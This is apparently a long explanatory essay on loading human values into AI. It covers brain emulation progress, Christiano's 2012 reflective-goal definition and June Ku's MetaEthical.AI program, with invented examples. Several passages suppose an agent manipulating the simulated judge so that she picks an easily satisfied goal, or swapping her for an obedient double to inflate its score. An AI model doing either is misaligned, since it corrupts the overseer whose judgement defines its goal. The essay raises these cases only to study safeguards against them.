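*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers whether a model of a person should include hunger. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which suggests leaving it out. But knowing what it is like to suffer seems to be part of why people care about others who suffer, so the model may need it. One option is to include hunger but not let the copy make decisions while hungry. The author also thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so the model may need a body and surroundings too. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each of these engineering decisions is also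 a decision about what matters to moral reasoning.

That seems right, but the designer can avoid many of these decisions by leaving nothing out. If he gives the copy a simulated body that gets hungry when the judge would, he doesn't have to decide whether hunger improves her judgement. He faces such decisions only when he departs from her ordinary life, for example to save money or to make the copy think better than she does.

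Her surroundings are more difficult, because they include other people. If she takes every hard case to her friend Ruth, part of her judging happens outside her brain, and a copy alone in a virtual room would lack that part. Even someone more independent may get many of their views from the people around them. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's basic norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that competing for status settles much of what remains. If so, an accurate copy of the judge's brain might gradually acquire different morals in different simulated towns. This would not make it a bad copy, since her own morals might also have changed if she had moved.

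### What researchers have mapped and simulated

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its wiring, and build a model that fits both. The table shows how far they had got with five species by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron counts are approximate.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time | What models reproduce |
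|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | About 50% of neurons | Basic behaviours, with a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with tracing still under way | About 80% of the brain | Control of eye position, and swimming in response to moving surroundings |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain, male and female | Tens of thousands of neurons | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
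| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Up to a million neurons, about 1% | Pieces of cortex, with some of the wiring inferred |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in hospital patients | Brain-sized networks of simplified neurons, as tests of the hardware |

Researchers published the first map of the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated everything the worm does. Zanichelli and colleagues rated models of different species on ten measures, and no model scored well on all of them. Most leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

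Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Researchers have used its wiring diagram to build models of the entire brain that correctly predict how some neurons respond and what certain circuits do, such as control grooming. But grooming is very different from moral judgement, and the models don't show whether the same amount of detail would capture whatever distinguishes Ned from Oscar in a human brain.

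The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping the judge's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and her neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish's. The images would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. Researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in a one-cubic-millimetre sample of human brain. Programs that trace neurons automatically now make far fewer errors than earlier ones, so the price will probably keep falling.

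Recording activity may be the more lasting obstacle. A dead brain can be preserved for as long as mapping takes, but activity has to be recorded in a living one, and there may be physical limits on how many cells can be recorded at once. Researchers therefore hope to learn from small animals how to predict what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, and to apply those methods to larger brains. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be built within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a rough guess of a few decades for a human brain.

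### Checking the copy

The field has no standard test for whether a model is the judge it is supposed to be. Zanichelli and colleagues want to test how a model behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances, as well as how well it predicts brain activity.

Disturbing specific regions would be an especially useful test, because it can distinguish a copy of a person's brain from a program that only imitates her answers. Magnetic pulses over the right temporo-parietal junction make people more lenient towards someone who tries to poison a friend and fails. If researchers interfered with the same region of the copy, it should become more lenient in the same way. The program would have no such region to interfere with.

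They should also give the judge and the copy the same new stories and compare their verdicts. This would be difficult with present methods, because mapping the wiring destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph them. The judge would be dead before the copy existed, so they would have to collect her verdicts on hundreds of stories beforehand, without using them to build the model, and then start the copy from a state in which it did not remember judging those stories.

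Testing a copy against the judge's own answers can support using it for the kinds of question she answered in life. No collection of those answers could confirm what she would have thought after another century, so a designer who wants the results of long reflection has to trust the model well beyond the evidence she left.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano's formal definition of a goal for an AI, from 2012, asks for exactly this sort of long reflection, but it doesn't require anyone to build an emulation. It only refers to one:

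1. Researchers record a large amount of data about a person, including what she perceives and how she responds.
2. Christiano defines the person as the simplest program consistent with the data.
3. He imagines this program in a setting with vast computing resources, where it can deliberate for as long as it needs, perhaps for centuries.
4. When it has finished, it outputs a *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a score.
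5. The agent's goal is to bring about outcomes that score as highly as possible.

If the person is the judge, she could spend decades on the principle of double effect alone. She might run simulations, argue with copies of herself, and read every book on ethics. She could end up giving a low score to a world where agents act as Ned does, or deciding that her old verdict on him was a mistake. Christiano doesn't have to know which, or what makes a moral view correct. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* describes this as an advantage over designs that build in a theory of what morality is.

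Nobody would run the program, and the agent doesn't need to. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to define but practically impossible to compute. People can still estimate that number, because a standard theorem implies that about one in every 10^30 numbers in the range is prime. Similarly, an agent could be confident that the judge would never give a high score to a world in which everyone had died in agony, however long she thought about it, well before it could predict what she would decide about Ned.

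In an article on Arbital, Christiano argues that an agent with this kind of goal would also behave sensibly while still unsure. It would know that its actions were good only if the person would approve of them after reflection, so it would have a reason to avoid drastic actions she might reject. He adds that her reflection only has to be as wise as the agent, because if the agent can't foresee some distant consequence of an act, her ability to foresee it wouldn't change the agent's choice.

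Christiano wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He claimed only that the definition was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning an agent could pursue it without restriction and not obviously cause a disaster. Later, in answer to a question titled *What is paul-boxing?*, he separated two ideas in the definition. One is to define a person as the simplest model of their behaviour, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "crypt". The other is to find out what someone values by asking what they would actually do in a favourable setting, which Christiano calls *explicit extrapolation*. He thinks explicit extrapolation matters more and that defining a person by the simplest model was never really necessary.

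### Whether the simplest program is the person

"Simplest" here means shortest, so the amount of data matters. Even if the judge gave verdicts without a break for eighty years, her 42 million answers would take up only about five megabytes, at one bit each. The shortest program consistent with those answers can't be much longer than that, because a program that just prints the list is consistent with them. But even one bit for each connection in her brain would take up more than twelve terabytes. If her verdicts were the only data, the simplest program would therefore be far smaller than a direct description of her brain, and there would be no reason to expect it to deliberate as she would. The recordings would need to include vastly more than her verdicts.

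Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, considers the possibility that the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions fit into a small program. If they do, then with more data the shortest way to predict the judge might be to simulate the entire universe and read off what happens at her desk. This program would contain the judge but would not identify which part of the simulation is her, so a designer would have no separate model of her to move into the imaginary setting.

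He also considers the possibility that someone with much greater computing power is simulating the person whom the researchers are recording. The simulator could predict the recording, alter the person's environment and so control the results. A program that includes such a simulator could match the data perfectly up to the last recorded moment and then output whatever the simulator wanted. The definition covers every possible program, so its author can't exclude this one for sounding far-fetched.

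One could change the measure of simplicity, for example by adding a penalty for long running times, which would count heavily against simulating a universe to predict one woman. Christiano thought such changes might solve individual problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

Other critics worry that a slightly wrong model of the judge might be insane rather than nearly right, just as a computer program usually stops working if someone changes a few of its bits at random. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano replies that such fragility makes a person easier to specify. If small errors in a model lead to wildly wrong predictions, a record of what the judge did will quickly rule out the faulty models.

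This is a good reply for faults that show up early, but not for faults that appear only after years of thinking or only in situations unlike any in the record, and the imaginary setting involves both. Christiano also replies that designers shouldn't read values directly from a model of a mind in any case. They should use the model to convey an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", which even a somewhat inaccurate model could convey. The judge and a slightly distorted version of her might disagree about Ned but agree that an agent should find out what people want before it acts.

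### What long isolation might do

A perfect model of the judge might still change for the worse during centuries alone with a powerful computer. She might become obsessed, talk herself into a bizarre theory, or forget why she cared about the men on the track. People work out their values largely by talking to others, and nobody has ever lived in such conditions. A designer also has to decide how long she should deliberate. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers this a harder question than the original one about right and wrong, which people have at least practised answering for thousands of years.

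Errors in her conclusions could do serious harm. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the possible utility functions to a landscape in which the right one is the highest peak. A traveller who stops on a lower hill may be fairly close to the right function, but an agent that pursues the wrong function as hard as it can will look for extreme outcomes, where two similar functions tend to differ most. The right function might instead be one that any searcher would eventually recognise and move towards, but the post's author would not rely on this with the future at stake.

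Defenders reply that the judge can take precautions. Anyone outside who can list the dangers of isolation can give her the list, and she would probably think of most of them herself. She could start with a week's work, restore a saved version of herself if something went wrong, and have rested copies check the conclusions of tired ones. She could also continue until her views stopped changing, which would not require knowing beforehand what they should be.

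These precautions would help more with sudden breakdowns than with slow change. If each version of her seemed reasonable to the one before, every step might pass the checks on the way to a view the original judge would find monstrous. Views can also stop changing because someone has become dogmatic. More generally, several improved versions of a person may disagree, and vast computing power doesn't remove this difficulty with idealisation.

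The agent itself is also a danger, because it gets a high score more easily if the judge chooses a goal that is easy to satisfy. If she tries to predict what the agent will do with her answer, for example by simulating it, the agent may gain a way to influence her. The program can refuse all input from the agent, but the judge would also have to be careful about what she simulated.

A more modest use of copies would avoid most of this. Ten copies could each spend a week on a mathematical problem. That is unlikely to change anyone's character, but it would not produce a moral goal.

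A later version of the idea replaces the imaginary deliberation with a real one. The agent keeps people safe, lets them deliberate however they like, and acts on what they finally conclude. Because the agent could now tamper with them directly, they also judge at short intervals how much of what they value has survived the latest changes in them. The agent's score is the product of these judgements and their final rating of the outcome. Suppose a judge keeps 99% of what she values through each of two periods and finally rates the outcome at 0.9. The agent scores 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.88. If it replaced her with an obedient double during one period, that period's score would be 0 and so would the product, however much the double praised the result. This is more practical than the 2012 version, but it is no longer extraction, because the agent relies on the living judge to finish the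 deliberation.

Some critics reject the whole approach because, as *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* complains, it hands the hard work to the copies.

### Having her answers without her principle

If all this worked, a designer would have an accurate copy of the judge and could get her verdict on any story at any hour, or on thousands at once. But the copy would be no better than she is at stating the principle behind those verdicts. If he asked why Ned may not throw the switch when Oscar may, its answer would be that the cases seem different. The copy would also keep her lapses and false beliefs.

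Asking more copies would not correct any of this. If the program had no random element, a thousand copies started from the same saved state and given the same story under the same conditions would all produce the same verdict. Their agreement would reflect only one person's opinion on one afternoon. A copy saved the next day might give a different verdict on a hard case.

However, he could learn things from a copy that nobody could learn from her. When researchers show people several cases, there is always a risk that the earlier ones will affect how they judge the later ones. He could restart the copy before every case, so that each was the first it had seen. He could also run it from the same state on Ned's story and on Oscar's, and look for where its activity first differs in a way that affects the verdict. Then he could change only that activity and see whether the verdict changed, an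 experiment for which magnetic pulses are too crude.

Copying a person's judgement first and understanding it later is therefore a reasonable plan, though the worm example suggests that the understanding may be slow to come. The designer also could not tell from the experiments, or from a brain scan, which of the influences he found were mistakes.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* mentions the hope that emulations could one day provide a "ground truth" for human values. A copy of the judge could provide a ground truth for what she would say, and a designer could use it to test programs that try to predict her with less computation. If the designer let the copy act rather than only answer questions, its circumstances would also matter. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats an uploaded person as an AI that has mostly human values but is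 extremely powerful and cut off from humanity. The judge has never been either, so her past verdicts are poor evidence of how she would behave in that position.

### Whether it would be wrong to run the copy

If the copy is conscious, it may be wrong to restart it before every case, disrupt parts of its brain and delete it afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be conscious. John Searle holds that a computer model of a mind need not have a mind, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't get anything wet. Chalmers holds that a system with the right causal organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of, and an emulation has that organisation by design. Zanichelli and colleagues leave the question out of their report, though *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* mentions that emulations might help scientists study consciousness.

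The judge could agree to the experiments before anyone scanned her. The copy would remember agreeing, but it, not the judge, would live through them, and it might change its mind. Someone who keeps the copy running only to answer questions is also using it as a means, which is what the judge objects to in Ned.

Christiano's definition may not avoid the problem, even though nobody runs the program. The agent still has to predict what the person would conclude, and one way to predict her very accurately is to simulate her in great detail. A designer who wanted to rule out suffering would need to know how detailed a simulation can be before it can suffer.

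## Reading values from a causal model of a brain

A copy of the judge would have her biases as well as her values, and Christiano's definition would let both develop for centuries. June Ku, who came to AI safety from philosophy, thinks this is a mistake. She would rather work out how a person reasons about what to value and extrapolate only that reasoning.

Her project, MetaEthical.AI, is a computer program that defines a goal for an AI. She introduced it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). The program takes in models of people's brains and returns a ranking of possible outcomes for the AI to pursue. Nobody has to state the judge's moral principles.

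### What the program assumes

Ku makes two very large assumptions. One is that the computer running the program has no limit on its power. The other is that the program already has a full and finely detailed model of what causes what in the world, including inside every adult's brain. She imagines an oracle supplying the model, but thinks whole brain emulations would probably also work.

These assumptions let Ku work on the philosophy without waiting for the engineering. She summarizes the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Nobody could build it because it would need infinite computing power, but it gives researchers something exact to approximate. Ku wanted to provide an equally exact target for an AI's goal.

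Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known programming language close to the mathematics of sets. A compiler catches some mistakes that would go unnoticed in prose, but few people can read the program, so she later wrote an outline in English, which she summarised in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

### Matching a brain with a decision algorithm

The program receives each brain as a *causal Markov model*, which consists of a list of variables, such as whether each neuron is firing, and a rule for calculating their next values. The model is Markov because the rule uses only the current values, so the past matters only through its effects on them. It is causal because it also describes what would happen if something outside the brain changed a variable, as when a magnetic pulse silences a neuron.

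A perfect model of this kind would predict that the judge will say "forbidden", but it would describe only neurons, not beliefs or values. The program therefore searches for a *decision algorithm* that the brain carries out. This algorithm describes the brain in terms of *credences* (degrees of belief) and preferences, and how these lead to decisions.

To test a candidate, the program pairs each brain state with a state of the algorithm. It can then get from a brain state to a decision either by running the brain and translating the result, or by translating the brain state first and running the algorithm. The candidate passes only if both methods always give the same decision, whatever the brain's inputs. Ku takes this test from Chalmers, whose account of implementation excludes Putnam's rock.

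More than one algorithm may pass. Ku's program chooses the one that does best on four further requirements:

- **Compression:** the algorithm gives a short description of how the brain moves from state to state.
- **Coherence:** its credences obey the laws of probability and fit the person's own picture of what causes what.
- **Instrumental rationality:** its decisions tend to serve its preferences, both when it chooses acts and when it chooses what to value.
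- **Ambition:** it explains as much of the brain as possible.

Coherence and instrumental rationality together make up what philosophers call *charity*, a preference for interpretations on which people are mostly reasonable.

### A judge with three cells

An invented example, far simpler than anything Ku's program is for, shows how the choice works. Suppose a tiny brain has three cells, each on or off. The first turns on when the brain reads about an act that uses someone as a means. At each step, the second cell copies the first cell's previous state, and the third copies the second's. The brain answers "forbidden" if the third cell is on and "permitted" if it is off.

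Two decision algorithms fit this brain, one principled and one perverse.

| | Principled | Perverse |
|---|---|---|
| When the second cell is on | Believes the act uses someone | Believes the act uses someone |
| When the second cell is off | Believes the act uses nobody | Believes the act uses nobody |
| Value of an act that uses someone | −1 | +1 |
| Value of an act that uses nobody | +1 | −1 |
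| Value of forbidding the act | 0 | 0 |
| How it chooses | Takes the higher value | Takes the lower value |

When the second cell is on, the principled algorithm compares −1 with 0 and forbids the act. The perverse one compares +1 with 0, takes the lower value and also forbids it. When the cell is off, both permit the act. Both algorithms pass the two-route test in all eight states of the brain, and their descriptions are equally long, so compression can't distinguish them. But the principled algorithm always takes the option it values more and the perverse one never does, so the criterion of instrumental rationality selects the principled one.

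A third candidate reverses the beliefs instead of the way of choosing. In it, the second cell is on when the brain believes the act uses nobody, and the brain likes acts that use people. This candidate also gives the right answers and always chooses the higher value. Coherence should exclude it, because the brain would come to believe that nobody is being used just after its first cell registered that someone was.

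The selection is less convincing if the brain makes mistakes. Suppose a fourth cell comes on during long stories and keeps the third cell off, so that the brain permits everything in a long story. On one reading, the brain dislikes all use of people but fails to act on this in long stories, so it takes its better option in three of the four kinds of story (long or short, with or without someone being used). On another, it dislikes the use of people only in short stories, so it takes its better option in all four. Each reading needs one extra clause, so they compress about equally well. Instrumental rationality favours the second reading, which counts an apparent mistake as part of the brain's values.

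### What the judge's thoughts refer to

The example's author supplied its labels, such as "uses someone". Ku's program has to work out what the states of a brain refer to without such labels. It starts with *sense data*, the states that the senses produce directly. In her theory, these refer only to their own occurrence, and other thoughts are logical and causal combinations of them, such as "the cause of this and that sensory state".

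The program may attribute the richer thought only when doing so explains the brain's activity better. If the judge covers the story with her hand, she no longer sees the black marks, but she expects to see them again when she moves it. Unlike a thought about her present sensations, a thought about the marks' cause explains this expectation. Ku gives reasoning in line with the axioms of Pearl's causal models as an example of evidence that would count.

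One commenter objected that desires can't be inside the head because they depend on what the brain is connected to. In a thermostat, for example, a metal spring bends as it warms and flips a switch. The same spring serves opposite purposes depending on whether the switch runs a heater or an air conditioner.

Ku replies that a term's meaning has two parts, its reference and its *intension*, which is roughly a function that gives the term's reference in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to exactly the same animals, but their intensions differ. She thinks a person's intensions depend only on the brain, and the program then uses its model of the world to find what the person's terms refer to. If the judge means by "permissible" whatever her neighbours mean by it, this could be part of the intension too, and the program would have to look at the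 neighbours.

The method is less reliable when a person's picture of the world is wrong. Suppose someone cares most about people's souls, but the world model contains no souls. The program could treat the concern as referring to nothing, or match it to whatever behaves most like souls are supposed to. That match might not be anything the person meant to care about.

### Applying her own standards to her values

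The AI should not yet serve the preferences that the program finds first, because people also have standards for deciding what to value and how to decide, which Ku calls *higher-order*. The judge might think, for example, that a factor she cannot defend should not affect her verdicts. By that standard, she should disregard her dislike of physical contact if she can't defend it.

Ku defines a brain's *rational utility function* as the one it would reach by making better decisions of this kind while avoiding unrelated distortions of its values. The long-story lapse could disappear at this stage if the judge's standards rule out a story's length as a reason. The four-cell brain has no such standards, so its lapse would remain a value permanently.

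Ku first tried to extract people's higher-order standards and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. Her program instead simulates all possible continuations of a brain, meaning all the ways the person might go on from now, and combines the values they end up with. It gives more weight to continuations that better satisfy the person's own standards, are more likely, and have more *agential identity*. This is her term for freedom from unrelated distortion, so that the result reflects the person's own dispositions rather than a stranger's.

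The numbers below are invented, and they assume that one simply multiplies the three weights, whereas Ku describes her full definition as rather complicated.

| Continuation of the judge | Meets her standards | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight | Verdict on Ned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the objections to her view | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.360 | Forbidden |
| Can't defend her view and drops it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | Permitted |
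| Joins a cult that tells her to drop it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.004 | Permitted |

The version of her in the cult gets very little weight, although that version would approve of how she got there. About 59% of the weight is on forbidding Ned's act.

This partly answers the worry that there are many ways to improve a person, since the designer doesn't have to choose one improved self. But with weights as close as these, the result depends heavily on how the program combines them. Multiplying the three numbers could give a different verdict from averaging them, and the judge probably has no opinion about which to do.

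Ku's treatment of errors is still more complete than the other routes' treatments. Ku counts a value as mistaken if the person would revise it by her own standards, so the designer doesn't have to list the mistakes or decide whether double effect is sound.

### Combining different people's values

To combine people's values, the program first restates them in terms of events in the world, because two people may use different concepts to think about the same event. It then applies a *social welfare function*, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking. Ku compares the result to a centre of gravity between people's utility functions.

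A commenter found a gap in the first version, which used only each person's order of preference. If the judge prefers outcome A to B and B to C, her ranking doesn't show whether she would choose B for certain over a coin toss between A and C, and an AI has to make such choices constantly. Ku agreed, and said she would probably have to make people rank *lotteries*, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. If the judge is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B is 70% of the way from C to A on the judge's scale.

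The same commenter pointed out that the compromise changes with how finely one divides up outcomes. If someone ranks A above three versions of B, and all of those above C, there are four steps from A to C, but only two if everybody agrees that the three versions are one outcome. Ku replied that she assumes in her first version that the list of things in the world is already settled, perhaps by the oracle or by the AI's own model.

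### How much of it works as code

Some readers of the first post doubted that the program was as complete as it looked. One expected it to contain steps nobody knows how to carry out, such as "map each brain to its rational self's values". Ku asked for an example of a function in the program that could not be computed. The only one she knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, which she uses to measure compression. No program can calculate it in every case, but she thought a finite approximation could replace it.

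Ku said the rest should be computable, though perhaps "super-duper exponentially exponential" in difficulty. That is hardly an exaggeration. A roundworm has about 300 neurons. If each could only be on or off, the worm's nervous system would have 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Ku's program would have to consider how a human brain responds to every possible input.

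Ku estimated that about 42% of the program's procedures had an automated test, and that these were generally the easier procedures, tested on simple cases. Code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. She expected many bugs in the untested parts but thought most would be minor, and she asked others to check her work.

Even testing every procedure would show only that the program does what Ku intended. The program might still be wrong about what makes a brain state a belief. Like Christiano's definition, it doesn't meet the ordinary failure condition, because nobody can run it. Ku calls the program a scaffold and says that someone who rejects one component could replace it with a different philosophical theory.

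The program also leaves out how to obtain the causal models. Nobody has a complete model of even a worm's brain, and the model of the world would have to cover everything people care about. Ku answers that a practical, scaled-down AI could estimate people's values from ordinary data about them. The exact definition would specify what the AI was trying to estimate.

That is a fair defence of having a definition, but Ku's doesn't answer the hardest practical question, which is how much evidence about the judge's brain an AI would need for a good estimate of her values. An AI that learned only from her verdicts would again struggle to separate her values from her mistakes, so it would also need evidence about how her brain reaches those verdicts.

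### A theory of ethics inside the program

Unlike Christiano's definition, Ku's includes a moral theory in which what a person should value depends on her own higher-order standards. If that theory is wrong, the AI would precisely pursue the wrong goal.

Designers could instead postpone the question. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* presents the argument that if an AI did what its users intended and was at least as good as they were at metaethics, they could ask it to work out the metaethics for them. But the users would still have to recognise a good answer, and Ku is unwilling to rely on any person's morality when so much is at stake. She observes that even the most virtuous people of the past had moral flaws that are glaring in hindsight.

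She describes her theory as neutral about what people's higher-order standards contain, though she suspects they amount to a form of reflective equilibrium. She also hopes to make the program less brittle. It could check whether people's concept of "ought" matches its built-in theory, and eventually correct the theory if it does not. She does not claim to have built this check, which would need its own theory of what makes a concept match.

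This neutrality is limited, because Ku mostly does not believe in norms that hold for every possible agent. She expects people's standards to overlap a good deal because people evolved together, and to differ somewhat because of upbringing and surroundings. A moral realist would object that a slave owner whose cruelty is acceptable by his own standards is still mistaken. Ku's program would record his approval accurately and leave the social welfare function to outweigh it.

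### Status and distortion

Another critic doubts that people have deep standards that could do this. *Reminder morality is unsolved* describes human morality as, by default, the product of competition for status, in which people compete over something that history settled on by accident, and it grows out of proportion. If the judge's friends admire whoever condemns Ned most fiercely, her verdict may come more from wanting their admiration than from any standard of her own. People in such a competition may even want to protect their views from further reflection.

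Ku accepts that status affects people's moral views. She replies that the program follows only changes that come from correct reasoning by a person's own standards, so it leaves out whatever status has added. A person's conscious wish never to reconsider would count for little unless the standards they implicitly rely on in reflection supported it. Ku thinks status is a greater problem for Christiano's definition, which simulates the whole person.

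Her reply assumes that competition for status distorts the judge's verdicts but not the judge's underlying standards, which nobody has established. If the judge learned those standards from the same competition, the program would faithfully apply them. A person's highest standard could be "Never question what our side believes", and reasoning correctly from it would lead to no new conclusions.

A commenter on Ku's outline raised a related objection, asking how the program could tell a distortion from a value when people's quirks are much of what makes them different. Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. She expects this definition to cover noise, bias and mere association, for example, but the program doesn't contain a list of distortions.

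For example, grief for her brother might make the judge harsher on Ned. The change would be legitimate if her standards required her to learn from such experiences, and a distortion if they required her to discount strong emotion. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide which it is. But many people have no standard that covers the case, or hold both of these standards, and Ku's definition then gives an answer only through the weights on different continuations.

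### Whether charity is a normative assumption

Ku's program observes the brain as well as behaviour, but it chooses between the principled and the perverse algorithm by assuming that people are roughly rational. That looks like one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer of behaviour needs.

Ku's best defence is that charity is part of what it means to have beliefs and values, just as being unmarried is part of what it means to be a bachelor. She draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining a system by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. On her view, a physical state is a belief or a desire if it plays the right role. If a state always made the three-cell judge choose the opposite of what it supposedly favoured, it would not play the role of a preference, so it would not be one.

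This is persuasive about the perverse algorithm, which hardly anyone would defend, but less so about the long stories. A judge can have values without being perfectly rational, so the meaning of "value" doesn't determine whether the fourth cell causes a lapse or expresses a preference. The more weight a designer gives to rationality, the fewer mistakes they will find.

Taken to the extreme, charity would favour Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do whatever she does. Compression may not exclude this explanation either, but Ku's other requirements are more likely to. When the judge learns that the man on Ned's track is a dummy and changes her verdict, her brain presumably goes through an intermediate step in which she takes this in. An algorithm that includes only her fondness for saying "forbidden" doesn't explain that step, so Ku's requirements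 should favour a more ambitious algorithm that does.

Other methods for finding an agent's values make comparable assumptions. Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that one can recover a person's causal beliefs, probabilities and utilities from her preferences over interventions, which are acts that set some variable to a chosen value. Their proof assumes that her preferences satisfy certain axioms, and these axioms fill much of the role that charity has in Ku's method.

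Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, considers agents inside a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. To find such an agent's utility function, he uses Bayes' theorem:

P(utility function | agent) ∝ P(agent | utility function) × P(utility function)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability of finding an agent like this one if it had that utility function. Estimating that probability requires some view about how agents pursue what they want.

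Charity is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a modest one, because it favours neither side in the dispute about Ned. Needing it is not by itself a reason to reject Ku's proposal, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable. The difficulty is how much weight to give it. Two designers could agree about every cell in the four-cell brain but weight charity differently, and then only one of them would build a machine that protects people in long stories.
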